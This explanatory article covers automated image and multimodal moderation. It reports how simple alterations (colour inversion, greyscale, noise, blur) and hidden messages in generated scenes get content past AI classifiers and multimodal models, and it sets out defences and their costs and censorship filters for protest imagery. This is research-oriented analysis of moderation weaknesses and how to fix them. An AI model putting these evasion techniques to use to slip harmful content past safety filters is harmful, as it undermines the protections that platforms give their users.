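Amazon's result is the unusual one. The researchers counted a picture as unsafe if Amazon's service returned any warning label, so the service must have returned none for 423 inverted images. A dependence on colour alone can't explain this, because when the images it had originally flagged were converted to greyscale, the service still caught over 98% of them. Inversion also swaps light and dark areas, so the classifier may rely on the usual pattern of light and shade on a body. Amazon doesn't publish enough about the model for outsiders to check this.

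Adding noise helped images evade the classifiers more than most of the fixed changes did. Enough noise will destroy any picture, so the researchers used a standard measure of structural similarity to limit how far an altered copy could depart from the original. At one of these limits, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, had an evasion rate of 45.53% against Amazon, 31.68% against Google and 30.37% against OpenAI.

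A further test removed the limit to find the weakest noise or blur that changed OpenAI's verdict. With one kind of noise, every image that the service had flagged passed at some strength, and with the two kinds of blur, 86% and 89% did. These figures are a weaker guide to real uploads than the others. Some of the copies may have been too degraded to recognise, in which case "safe" was a reasonable verdict. Each image also had many more chances to pass than a picture that someone uploads once.

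Partly because OpenAI's service is free to use, the researchers tested it on two more collections. One was the sexual, violent and self-harm images from *UnsafeBench* (2024), a benchmark of photographs and AI-generated pictures. The other was the Hateful Memes collection.

| Collection | Images | Flagged unaltered | Evasion rate, greyscale | Evasion rate, colours inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic images | 1,000 | 912 | 4.17% | 8.11% |
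| UnsafeBench, three categories | 3,010 | 704 | 16.34% | 34.66% |
| Hateful Memes | 11,605 | 1,337 | 13.61% | 21.47% |

Averaged over all the changes, self-harm images in UnsafeBench passed most often after alteration and violent ones generally least often. Such differences may arise because some pictures score closer to the threshold than others. A pornographic photograph that scores far above the threshold can stay blocked even after a large drop in score, but an ambiguous picture just above it will pass after a small one. *UnsafeBench* provides some evidence for this, reporting that classifiers tended to give AI-generated images lower confidence scores than real ones and that most classifiers were also easier to mislead on AI-generated images. Alecci and colleagues report verdicts without scores, so their audit can't show whether this explanation is right.

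They conclude that building a filter on a large general-purpose model does not by itself make it secure. The figures support this, since OpenAI's filter, which is built on such a model, failed on thousands of altered images. The figures don't show whether such filters are more secure than older classifiers, because Amazon and Google do not disclose what kind of model they use. In *UnsafeBench*, filters built on vision-language models were the most robust to optimised changes, while conventional classifiers still classified only about 30% to 51% of altered real images correctly. OpenAI's filter dates from September 2024, so one built on a current model might do better.

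### A gap in coverage

OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 11.5% of the unaltered Hateful Memes images. Many of the memes are harmless, and the service does not check pictures for hate at all, so the low rate does not mean that the other images evaded detection. The service's documentation, *Moderation*, marks its hate and harassment categories "Text only". A picture sent without accompanying text scores 0 in those categories, whatever it shows.

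Alecci and colleagues sent each meme as a picture, without a separate copy of its words. The 1,337 memes that the service flagged must therefore have triggered one of the categories that cover pictures, which are sexual content, violence and self-harm. Inverting the colours then changed the verdict on about 287 of them. These are real failures to keep recognising content such as violence. But the researchers go too far in presenting them as evidence that the service is fragile where harm arises from words and picture together. The hate score was zero before and after the alteration, so the test does not show how well the model combines the two. For this reason, the same researchers left out the categories that the service does not support in pictures when they used UnsafeBench.

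An alteration has deceived a filter only if the filter flags the original and passes the altered copy. If the original also passes, the filter may have made an ordinary error, or its operator may never have included that kind of content. A photograph of a blank sheet of paper would pass OpenAI's service even if the model clearly recognised the scene, because none of the service's 13 categories concerns protest or politics.

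Training on altered pictures can't raise the hate score for images, which is always zero because the hate category covers only text. An operator could partly work around this by extracting the words from each meme with OCR and submitting them as text. That would catch a slur but miss an insult like the one in the skunk meme.

Customers could easily overlook such a gap. OpenAI's announcement of the service, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, says that it accepts text and images, then lists hate among the categories it assesses. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) does mark the categories that cover only text, including sexual content involving minors. An explicit picture of a child could still trigger the general category for sexual content. The document's accuracy figures also cover only text, so they don't show customers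 how often the service misses violent photographs.

### Altered text

Text filters have a similar weakness. Most people can read a sentence with a few misspelled words or odd characters, but a program may process the altered words as different words. Alecci and colleagues cite studies from 2018 and 2026 in which typing errors and typographic changes got messages past moderation systems. The same research includes pictures that hide writing from a model but not from people, which the next section covers.

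Altering a picture can also defeat the step that extracts its text. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, added random noise to a picture of some writing. People could still read it easily, but Google's service found no text, so a filter that searched the service's output for keywords would have found none.

### Defences and their costs

The oldest defence is to train the classifier on altered images with their correct labels. In adversarial training, a program repeatedly calculates the most damaging small change to each training image and adjusts the classifier to label the changed image correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version in 2014 to reduce a network's errors on handwritten digits.

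Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tried a newer version on the detection of explicit images. Their detector uses CLIP, a model that summarises a picture as a long list of numbers. It compares a new picture's summary with those of 1,000 labelled pictures and adopts the label of the nearest one. An optimised change moves an explicit picture's summary close to those of safe pictures. The researchers therefore retrained CLIP to keep the summary of an altered picture near the original one. If φ₀ is the old model and φ the new one, the training minimises

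max ‖φ₀(*x*) − φ(*x* + *δ*)‖²,

where the maximum is over all small changes *δ*. They also tested the retrained model together with a detector from LAION, an organisation that compiles large collections of images.

| Detector | Explicit images caught | Altered explicit images caught | Safe images passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 99.4% | 4.2% | 95.4% |
| Retrained CLIP | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% |
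| Retrained CLIP with LAION's detector | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% |

The retrained detector and the pair do much better on altered images, but they also block more innocent ones. Out of a million safe pictures, the ordinary detector would block 46,000, the retrained one 78,000 and the pair 104,000. Whether the improvement justifies the extra blocking depends on how many people upload optimised images. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) observed that most image classifiers in use at the time had no adversarial training, because it tended to reduce accuracy on normal images, slow down training and complicate the work.

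Training a network on one kind of altered image may not help it with another, and can even make it less accurate. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) found that networks trained on a particular distortion outperformed people on it. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on a second type of noise that looks much the same to people. When Hosseini and colleagues added shifted and mirrored digits to a network's training images, its accuracy on digits with inverted colours fell from about 35% to 12%. A platform would therefore have to train on every kind of change it expects, then test for the ones it left out.

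Another defence is to run the unchanged classifier on several versions of each upload. Colour inversion is the easiest case because repeating it restores the original picture. It replaces each pixel value *v*, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − *v*, and 1 − (1 − *v*) = *v*. A filter that checked every upload and its negative would recover nearly all of the 423 images that Amazon's service lost. The colours lost in greyscale conversion can't be calculated from what is left. Noise can be partly removed. In their test of Google's service, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran put their noisy pictures through a standard noise filter, and the service then gave mostly the same labels as for the originals.

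Each additional version costs another request to the service and is another opportunity to block something harmless. Suppose that a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of safe pictures and the platform checks five versions of each, blocking the picture if any version is flagged. If the errors were independent, it would wrongly block

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

of safe pictures. The true share would probably be lower, since a picture that causes a false alarm in one version is likely to do so in others. Alecci and colleagues recommend preprocessing and repeated checks but did not test either, so nobody knows how much these measures would have reduced the evasion rates in their audit.

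Which side has the advantage also depends on who acts last. Gilmer and colleagues explain that a defender who can collect altered images after people start posting them can train a new model on those examples. Someone who can test new alterations against the updated filter then regains the advantage. Many programs meant to detect adversarial examples had already failed in this way when other researchers designed changes to evade them.

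Using several different filters makes it harder for one alteration to defeat them all. Inverting the colours, which made Amazon's classifier miss many images, had little effect on WeChat's filter, which uses a list of known pictures. The benefit depends on whether the filters miss the same images. After colour inversion, OpenAI's service would miss up to 162 of the 1,000 pornographic images and Google's up to 77. If their errors were unrelated, about 12 images would get past both. If OpenAI's service missed every image that Google's missed, 77 would get past both, and adding OpenAI's service to Google's would catch nothing more. The audit gives no figures for the overlap.

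Human reviewers can easily recognise an inverted photograph, but only if they receive it. OpenAI's documentation advises customers to treat scores as signals for their own rules, not as automatic decisions to block. If a platform sent images with middling scores to reviewers, they would see altered images whose scores had fallen partway, but not those whose scores had dropped almost to zero. A platform could instead send them pictures that look altered, since few people post photographic negatives or heavily speckled photographs. Reviewers would then also receive X-rays, art and old scans, and they would have to look at every explicit or violent picture that the filter couldn't classify.

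## Multimodal models as moderators

A human reviewer looks at a picture, reads the caption and decides whether the two together break a written rule. A multimodal model attempts the same task in one program, so it could catch posts that lists of words and pictures miss, such as the skunk meme or perhaps a photograph of a blank sheet. It can still fail to detect something in the picture or misinterpret what it detects.

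### From picture to verdict

The model first uses an image encoder to turn the picture into numbers. A common type, the vision transformer, cuts the picture into small square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers and adjusts each list according to the other patches. After training, the numbers reflect what the patches show, such as fur or brickwork, more than their exact colours.

The language part of the model then processes these numbers together with the words of the post and the platform's rules. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the whole input as one prompt,

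*q* = (instruction, policy, content),

from which the model estimates the probability that the content breaks the policy. The paper's sample prompt also has places for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model returns a verdict, a probability and its reasoning. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small model that returns only labels when speed matters and adds brief reasoning on request. Written reasons help a reviewer check a verdict, although a plausible reason does not prove that the model reached the verdict that way.

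Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can change the rules without retraining the model. Policies can be long, with about 3,000 words for Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, and more than 26,000 for Meta, according to Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They tested whether current models could apply Bluesky's policy to 4,000 real posts, which members of the team had also labelled by hand.

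The table shows results for 1,000 posts chosen at random. Recall is the share of unsafe posts that a system flagged, and precision is the share of flagged posts that were unsafe. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open model) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
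| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Bluesky's combination of software and human moderators flagged no safe posts but found only about one in eight unsafe ones. Gemini 3.5 found two-thirds of the unsafe posts, but the annotators considered 45% of the posts it flagged to be safe. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much importance a platform gives to avoiding wrongful removals, and F1 does not take this into account. The annotators judged only 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, so a difference of one or two posts would noticeably change these scores.

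When the policy gave only a short definition of each label, the models flagged far more posts than the annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags. For Gemini 3.5, example posts worked nearly as well as written rules, with an F1 of 0.59, but cost 2.7 times as much because the model had to process them with every new post.

Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to apply a fixed set of safety categories, did worse than the general-purpose Llama 4 model it was based on. Its F1 was 0.14 with those categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the Llama 4 model reached 0.44. This suggests that training a model to apply one set of rules can make it worse at applying another.

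Running Gemini 3.5 over the 4,000 posts cost between $26 and $49, depending on how much of the policy the prompt included. At the higher price, a platform with 100 million posts a day would pay about $1.2 million daily. Operators therefore have good reason to use cheaper programs first and send only some posts to a large model.

### Dividing the work between programs

Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026), in *KidsNanny*, describe a filter for children's services whose language model never receives the picture. It works as follows:

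1. An image classifier estimates how likely the picture is to be unsafe, and an object detector lists any objects relevant to safety. This takes about 12 milliseconds.
2. OCR extracts any writing.
3. If the classifier finds the picture unsafe or ambiguous, or if there is writing in it, a text-only language model receives the object labels and the extracted text. It returns a verdict and an explanation.

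The full process takes about 120 milliseconds. A picture that seems clearly safe and contains no writing skips the language model.

KidsNanny's developers tested the filter on 1,054 images from the sexual category of *UnsafeBench*. Adding OCR and the language model raised accuracy only from 80.3% to 81.4%, since most of these pictures were unsafe because of what they showed. They then picked out 44 pictures whose safety depended mainly on writing. KidsNanny caught all 25 of the unsafe ones, while two multimodal models trained for safety, ShieldGemma-2 and LlavaGuard, caught 21 and 14.

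Twenty-five pictures are too few to establish that KidsNanny catches every unsafe one. A filter that caught 89% of such pictures in the long run would still catch 25 in a row about one time in 20. KidsNanny also wrongly flagged 8 of the 19 safe pictures, while ShieldGemma-2 wrongly flagged 14. A program that flagged everything would have caught all 25 unsafe pictures too. The company that makes KidsNanny ran the test. The three systems differ in much more than OCR, so the test doesn't isolate how much of the advantage came from extracting the text. It's plausible that OCR helped, because ShieldGemma-2's developers had said their model wasn't meant to cover harm that arises from a picture and its writing together.

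Such a pipeline can handle some posts whose meaning depends on both the image and the text. If the detector returns "skunk" and OCR returns "Love the way you smell today", a text-only language model has enough information to recognise the insult. But if the detector's labels cover only weapons and body parts, the language model receives only the caption, which reads as a compliment.

Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, describe a system they built at Meta that uses a full description of a post instead of a few labels. A multimodal model writes the description, and a second model compares it with the policy without receiving any other information about the post. They tried the system on misleading advertisements, where the linked page doesn't deliver what the advertisement promises.

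Without extra training, the two-step system identified honest advertisements about as well as a single model, with F1 scores of 64.9 and 64.1 out of 100. The researchers then trained the describing model by rewarding descriptions that led the second model to the right verdict, and retrained the second model on the improved descriptions. After three rounds, the two-step system scored 79.3, compared with 75.3 for a single model trained in the ordinary way. The gain suggests that a general description often leaves out details that a particular rule depends on.

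### The blank sheet, step by step

Suppose a woman posts an uncaptioned photograph of herself holding up a blank sheet of paper in a city street at night. On Bluesky, the correct verdict would be "safe", because none of the nine labels its moderation service mainly uses covers protest. A censor's filter would need several steps to block the picture for its meaning.

| Step | Knowledge needed | Single multimodal model | Pipeline like KidsNanny |
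|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the sheet | What paper looks like in a person's hands | Probably able to | Only if the detector has a label for paper |
| Register that it is blank | That a sign normally has writing on it | Probably able to, especially if asked | OCR returns no text, as it would for a beach |
| Connect it with protest | How people have used blank paper | Possible if its training or the policy covers this | Possible only if the language model runs and receives "paper" |
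| Judge this particular photograph | Date, place, account and replies | Possible if the operator supplies them | Possible if the operator supplies them |
| Apply the rule | What the censor forbids | Needs a written policy | Needs a written policy |

A pipeline like KidsNanny would probably stop before running its language model, because the classifier would find nothing unsafe and OCR would find no text. A street sign in the background would trigger the language model, but the model might then receive only "person" and the name of the street.

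The system that Ahmed's team built would do better if its description mentioned a woman holding up a blank sheet. If the description mentioned only a woman in a street, the second model would have no information about the sheet. The argument about empty OCR text therefore applies to the description too.

A single multimodal model avoids this loss because the encoder's numbers go directly to the part that applies the policy. The model still needs to have learned that blank signs are connected with protest. A model whose training data ended in October 2022 could have learned about blank signs in Hong Kong and Russia, but not about the protests after the Urumqi fire. A developer may also have trained the model to refuse political pictures, as some Chinese developers seem to have done.

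An operator can tell the model what it doesn't know by adding a sentence to the policy, for example that people are holding up blank paper to protest. As with a keyword list, somebody first has to notice the new symbol. But unlike a fingerprint, this sentence could apply to every photograph of the gesture, from any angle. Multimodal models could therefore make it much easier for censors to handle large numbers of original recordings, which they had difficulty doing in November 2022.

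It is an open question how reliably current models would carry out these steps. ASPI tested models with White Paper images, but it asked them what the pictures meant, not whether the pictures broke a rule.

### Messages hidden in ordinary scenes

Image generators can also produce pictures in which the arrangement of an ordinary scene forms a word or symbol, which is harder to recognise than a sheet of paper. In one well-known example, the clothes of people walking down a city street at night form the word "OBEY" when viewed from a distance.

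Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, made 1,860 such pictures from 62 hateful messages (23 slurs and 39 images of symbols). Three annotators could recognise the message in 1,571 of them. They saw it at once in 1,031 of these, and in the other 540 only when they viewed blurred or shrunken versions.

The researchers gave the pictures to six moderation classifiers and nine multimodal models. For comparison, they also submitted the original 62 messages, displayed openly. The table shows some of the results.

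| System | Slurs, shown openly | Slurs, hidden | Symbols, shown openly | Symbols, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 (open-source classifier) | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| Microsoft's multimodal moderation service | 21.7% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 1.0% | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 4.3% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% |

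GPT-4o provides the clearest evidence that hiding a message works. It flagged every slur and symbol that was in plain view but almost none of the hidden ones. The results for Google's and OpenAI's moderation services are much weaker evidence, because both missed nearly all the slurs even when they weren't hidden. OpenAI's service doesn't check pictures for hate at all, which explains its low scores.

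Q16 was the best classifier, flagging at most 24.5% of the pictures, but even that may overstate its ability to detect hidden messages. It flagged about 19% of the pictures whose messages people could hardly make out, not far below the 23% to 26% for obvious ones, so it may often have been responding to the scene itself, such as a ruined building. The best multimodal result was 10.2%, from LLaVA-Next, an open model, when the researchers prompted it to work step by step. When they only asked whether a picture was hateful, the same model had flagged just 8.7% of the openly displayed slurs. The test contained no harmless illusions, so its results can't show whether a model detects hidden hate or would flag a tenth of any set of pictures.

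Qu and colleagues also asked the models to say what was hidden in each picture, and added 260 harmless pictures with hidden digits. No model named more than 9.5% of the digits correctly. A hidden "7" is not hateful and there was no reason to avoid mentioning it, so the main problem was evidently that the models did not detect the hidden content. When asked about a picture that concealed a misogynist symbol, GPT-4o described a damaged building and missed the symbol.

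The researchers trace the problem to the image encoder. They examined CLIP, which Q16 and several of the multimodal models use to represent images as numbers, and found that it gave pictures of the same scene similar numbers whatever word was hidden in them. These numbers were also closer to those for a description of the scene than to those for the hidden message. CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions, which usually mention the most prominent objects, so its training did little to teach it to record a large, faint shape running through a crowd. Such illusions were also rare in its training data, which predates the generators that made them popular.

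This explanation fits the evidence for models that use CLIP. GPT-4o and Gemini had the same difficulty, but outsiders can't inspect their encoders to check whether the cause is the same.

Blurring gives some further support. People often find a hidden word by stepping back or squinting, which removes detail and leaves the broad shapes. When the researchers blurred the pictures and then increased their contrast, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70%, and Q16's from 21% to 82%. The language part of GPT-4o had not changed, so it could evidently recognise many of these messages once the encoder passed on the relevant shapes. *SemVink* (2025) found a similar effect with hidden words and objects that were not hateful. The models identified at most 5.4% of them in the original pictures, but far more when the researchers shrank the pictures.

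Blurring can also reveal harmless shapes, which a filter must tell apart from hateful ones. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, included the hidden digits in their test and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful pictures caught and the share of harmless ones passed. Filters that always applied the same alteration reached about 60% at most, compared with 50% for guessing. This test was separate from the one with GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how many harmless pictures GPT-4o would flag after blurring.

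Their own detector makes seven versions of each picture, including a blurred one, one with stronger contrast and one reduced to outlines. A trained component weights each version. The detector then compares the result with a library of known slurs and symbols, while another component classifies the picture as harmful or harmless. On hidden messages that were not in its training data, its balanced accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 79.5% for a version that used only the original pictures. It correctly let through 90.6% of the harmless digits. An operator can add a symbol to the library without retraining.

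Chen and Soydaner published in July 2026 but took their scores for general-purpose models on these pictures from the earlier study. Several newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2, so current models may do considerably better than those scores suggest.

### Detecting a message and understanding it

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, measured detection and interpretation separately. They made more than 4,500 posts in which a picture supplied a missing word, such as "die", that made the accompanying text harmful. For each post they recorded whether a model recognised the word and whether it recognised the harm. As a control, they also showed the same words in black on a white background. These are the results for one of the twelve models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B:

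| How the word appears | Word recognised | Harm recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Black text on white | 100% | 97.5% |
| Objects arranged into letters | 73.7% | 78.0% |
| Slight changes in brightness | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| Parts of the scene that together suggest letters | 0.6% | 11.3% |

The control shows that the model could usually understand these messages when it could read them, so it failed on the other pictures mostly because it didn't detect the word. In the last row, it recognised both the word and the harm in only 0.6% of posts, so most of its correct verdicts must have come from something other than the hidden word, perhaps the surrounding text or a lucky guess. A platform that counted only correct verdicts would overestimate how many hidden words the model found.

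Another model, Qwen3-VL-30B, had more trouble with interpretation. It read 99.7% of the words in the control but recognised the harm in only 78.7% of the posts. Clearer pictures would not have fixed those errors, because the model had already read the words.

People do much better when they know there is something to find. Four participants told to look for hidden words found 96% to 98% of them. Another 114, who were not warned, judged six posts each and recognised the harm 64% to 89% of the time, depending on the type of picture and the device. A fair number of ordinary users would therefore miss some of these messages, as would the filter.

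SmuggleBench, a benchmark published in 2026, also separates failures to perceive harmful content from failures to reason about it.

The two problems need different remedies. Blurring or shrinking a picture can help a model detect a hidden word, as can training it on similar pictures. Li and colleagues found that this training mainly affected the early layers of the image encoder. These methods don't help with a photograph of a protester holding a blank sheet, because the model may already recognise the sheet. To moderate the photograph correctly, it needs background knowledge, a policy that covers the case or information about the rest of the conversation. Majumdar and colleagues tested models on posts without the surrounding threads or linked pages, so they could not measure how much this context would help.

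Some apparent failures of interpretation are disagreements about the rules, which a more capable model can't eliminate. When Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen 3.5, labelled Bluesky posts differently, two of the researchers independently chose the better label. Their agreement was only fair, at 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For posts that Gemma 4 labelled rude and Qwen 3.5 labelled safe, they chose the same label only 40% of the time.

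### What companies are using

Platforms have begun to hand more of these judgements to AI. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it is moving to "AI-first enforcement" in stages, wherever new systems consistently outperform the existing ones in tests. It says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online and can follow changing code words and emoji meanings. In one early test, software identified a fake shop from the combination of a real company's logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address.

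Meta reports that a system for detecting sexual solicitation by adults caught more than twice as much forbidden content as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. These are Meta's own figures from early tests, and the company doesn't give the sample sizes or the number of permitted posts removed. Staff still write the policies and make high-impact decisions, such as the final ruling on an appeal against losing an account. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported in June that Meta was speeding up its move to language models and would give them more of its human review work by the end of the year.

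A platform might want a model that judges more than the picture because an ordinary-looking advertisement can lead people to illegal material without showing any of it. MediaPost's *Meta: We're Using AI To Fight Child Sex Abuse Ads* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta announced a language model trained to find "seemingly benign ad content" that the company strongly suspects of secretly directing people to illegal content or harmful activity.

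The announcement followed repeated failures in Meta's advertising review. Campbell's (2026) *Meta apps displayed ads that contained AI-generated CSAM* reported that researchers had found more than 50 advertisements that broke the company's rules on child sexual abuse material. Some of the illegal content was in the advertisements themselves, so hidden meaning can't explain every failure. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found that many such advertisements came from Facebook accounts with no posts, few or no followers and the same profile picture. A filter that compares accounts could use that pattern even when an individual advertisement looks harmless.

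*Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety*, a paper by Google researchers, proposes building a profile of each advertiser from its advertisements, web domains and targeting, then asking a language model whether the advertiser is likely to break the rules. The researchers concentrated first on identifying honest advertisers, because inconsistent decisions about similar advertisements frustrate honest businesses and give dishonest ones more chances to get prohibited advertisements approved.

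Even a model that interprets everything correctly can classify only the content it receives. Meta (2026) describes cloaking, in which a website shows one page to the advertising review system and another to users. The company says it now uses AI to analyse cloaking and detect advertisements that redirect people to harmful sites. If the review system receives only the harmless page, it is correct to classify that page as safe, and the platform has to discover the deception from other evidence, such as users' reports.

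## Wider filters and the innocent content they block

A censor who wants to remove photographs of a blank-sheet protest has no forbidden word or known image to search for, so the filter has to detect the scene itself, such as a person in a street holding a pale rectangle at chest height. Photographs of tourists unfolding maps in the street, or of students posing with certificates that the flash has turned white, can look similar. A filter wide enough to catch most protest photographs will also catch some of these, and it will usually catch far more innocent photographs than protest ones.

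### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose people post 10 million photographs on a platform in one day, and 100 of them show a blank-sheet protest. A detector finds 95% of the protest photographs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are invented, but a 1% error rate would be quite good. The ordinary explicit-image detector that Croce and colleagues tested wrongly blocked 4.6% of safe pictures.

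The detector correctly flags 0.95 × 100 = 95 photographs. It also wrongly flags 0.01 × 9,999,900 = 99,999, so only about one flag in 1,050 is right.

More generally, let *p* be the share of photographs that show a protest, *r* the share of those that the detector finds, and *f* the share of other photographs that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

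When *p* is very small, the result depends almost entirely on *f*. Finding every protest photograph would add only five correct flags. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 105,000 innocent photographs.

Whether an operator would accept the original detector depends on how much wrongful blocking harms it. Someone who posts one photograph a day would lose three or four a year on average, and a commercial platform would probably get a lot of complaints. A Chinese platform has to weigh those complaints against the fines for leaving forbidden posts up, so it may tolerate many more errors. A teacher who often photographs whiteboards would also lose more pictures than someone who photographs cats.

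### What captions, times and places change

An operator can avoid many false flags by checking only photographs that are more likely to show a protest. The table shows results for the same detector on different sets of photographs, again with invented figures.

| Photographs checked | Protest photographs among them | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
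| All 10 million on an ordinary day | 100 | 95 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 from one city district that evening | 80 | 76 | 499 | 13% |
| 2,060 with "white paper" in the caption or comments | 60 | 57 | 20 | 74% |
| All 10 million on a day of mass protest | 10,000 | 9,500 | 99,900 | 9% |

Using captions gives the most accurate flags, but it excludes the 40 protest photographs without those words. The detector also misses three of the other 60, so 43 out of 100 get through. Checking one district lets 24 through.

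On the day of a mass protest, the detector's flags are right more often because more people are protesting, even though the detector itself is no better than before. A detector that is useless for most of the year could therefore be worth switching on for a week, once somebody has noticed that a protest has started.

The caption result is probably too favourable, because it assumes that the detector still wrongly flags only 1% of innocent photographs. Innocent photographs captioned "white paper" often do show paper. If the detector wrongly flagged half of those 2,000 pictures, only about 5% of its flags would be right.

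A filter can also wrongly block an account because of its behaviour. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, describes how Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during its day of action on 17 October 2026. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Neither explanation concerns what the coalition's pictures showed. If the first was even partly right, the filter reacted to activity that any large protest produces on its busiest day.

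### Blocking everything for a day

The widest filter turns off a whole feature, so it needs no detector. On 4 June 2017, the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, Weibo stopped millions of overseas users from posting any picture or video, the South China Morning Post (2017) reported. Users inside China could not change their profile information or add pictures to comments. Zhang (2019) reported that China's main video and livestreaming sites disabled new profile photos, new accounts and live comments around the same date in 2019. On 4 June 2025, WeChat users could not change their profile pictures, according to Radio Free Asia's *Tiananmen Mothers face blackout as China tries to silence memory* (2025).

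Disabling a feature stops everything people would post through it, including candles, blank squares and symbols that nobody has thought of yet. In 2022, when people made white squares their profile pictures, disabling profile picture changes would have stopped them without any analysis of the images. Nearly everything this kind of block stops is innocent, but a platform can limit the disruption by keeping the block short. Weibo's restrictions in 2017 lasted from Saturday to Monday.

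The companies gave other reasons. Weibo and the video sites cited system upgrades, and Tencent said it was "purifying the online environment" during the college entrance examinations. Zhang noted that the connection with the anniversary was unclear in 2019, but the date seems unlikely to have been a coincidence each time.

Platforms widen word filters when people stop using the obvious words. On 13 October 2022, a banner on Sitong Bridge in Beijing called for Xi Jinping's removal. By the next day, Weibo was limiting search results for "Beijing" to posts from verified accounts, according to an AFP report in The Vibes (2022). The hashtag "I saw it", which some people had used to refer to the banner, returned no results. One user reported a 60-day suspension for posting that phrase, according to The Standard's *China censors word Beijing after rare protest in city*. QQ Music also stopped carrying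 "Sitong Bridge", a song lamenting the ups and downs of life.

The China Project's *The Beijing protest that turned thousands into ‘digital ghosts’* describes a freelance writer with 12,000 WeChat subscribers who scheduled a post quoting that song. WeChat permanently suspended his public account before the post appeared. The lyrics could have been a covert reference to the banner, but a filter that reacted to the title would have blocked them whether or not they were.

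### How chatbots treat political photographs

ASPI's tests of Chinese and American models are some of the best evidence of how a wide filter treats pictures, though they measured whether chatbots answered questions about photographs, not whether platforms removed posts.

The ASPI researchers chose images on 12 topics that they expected to trigger censorship and added three control groups of 10 to 20 images each. They asked about each image in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and asked every question three times. They tested two Chinese models, Qwen and GLM, each through a service connected with its developer and through an American host.

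| Model and how the researchers reached it | Sensitive images it answered questions about |
|---|---|
| Qwen, through Alibaba | Under 30% |
| Qwen, through an American host, in English | 98% |
| Qwen, through an American host, in Simplified Chinese | 80% |
| Qwen, through an American host, in Traditional Chinese | 65% |
| GLM, through Z.AI | None on party leaders or Uyghur protests, and under 30% on several other topics |
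| GLM, through an American host | Nearly all |
| ChatGPT, Gemini, Ernie and DeepSeek | Nearly all |

Alibaba's service usually returned an error message about "inappropriate content" in the input or output, which suggests that a separate filter blocked the exchange. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues found such filters in Chinese chatbot services by sending 1,200 text queries and recording the network traffic (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*). Some filters blocked the question, while others blocked the search results or the answer. Some services had already sent a nearly complete answer to the user's device when the filter hid it, so the model itself had not refused.

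Qwen's refusals in Chinese through the American host, by contrast, were almost always explicit and written by the model, so ASPI infers that some of the censorship is in the model itself.

Alibaba's filter apparently also blocked innocent pictures that looked like its targets. Qwen answered every question about the control group, which mostly showed foreign protests, through the American host, but only 85% of them through Alibaba.

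The 85% is a rough figure because the group has at most 20 images, so the remaining 15% could come from about three images that the filter blocked repeatedly. Even so, 15% is far above the 1% in the invented example. A detector can therefore have a low average error rate and still block a large share of the pictures that most resemble its target.

Counting refusals also misses subtler censorship. Ernie answered nearly every question, but when shown images of Tiananmen it was among the models least likely to mention the crackdown or the protesters' demands. DeepSeek left out many of the same words, although ASPI thinks this small model may not have recognised the events.

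Companies may well filter chatbots more strictly than posts, because a refusal delays the user by only a few seconds and the company is responsible for what its own model writes. So we can't use the 15% to estimate the share of protest photographs that a Chinese platform would remove.

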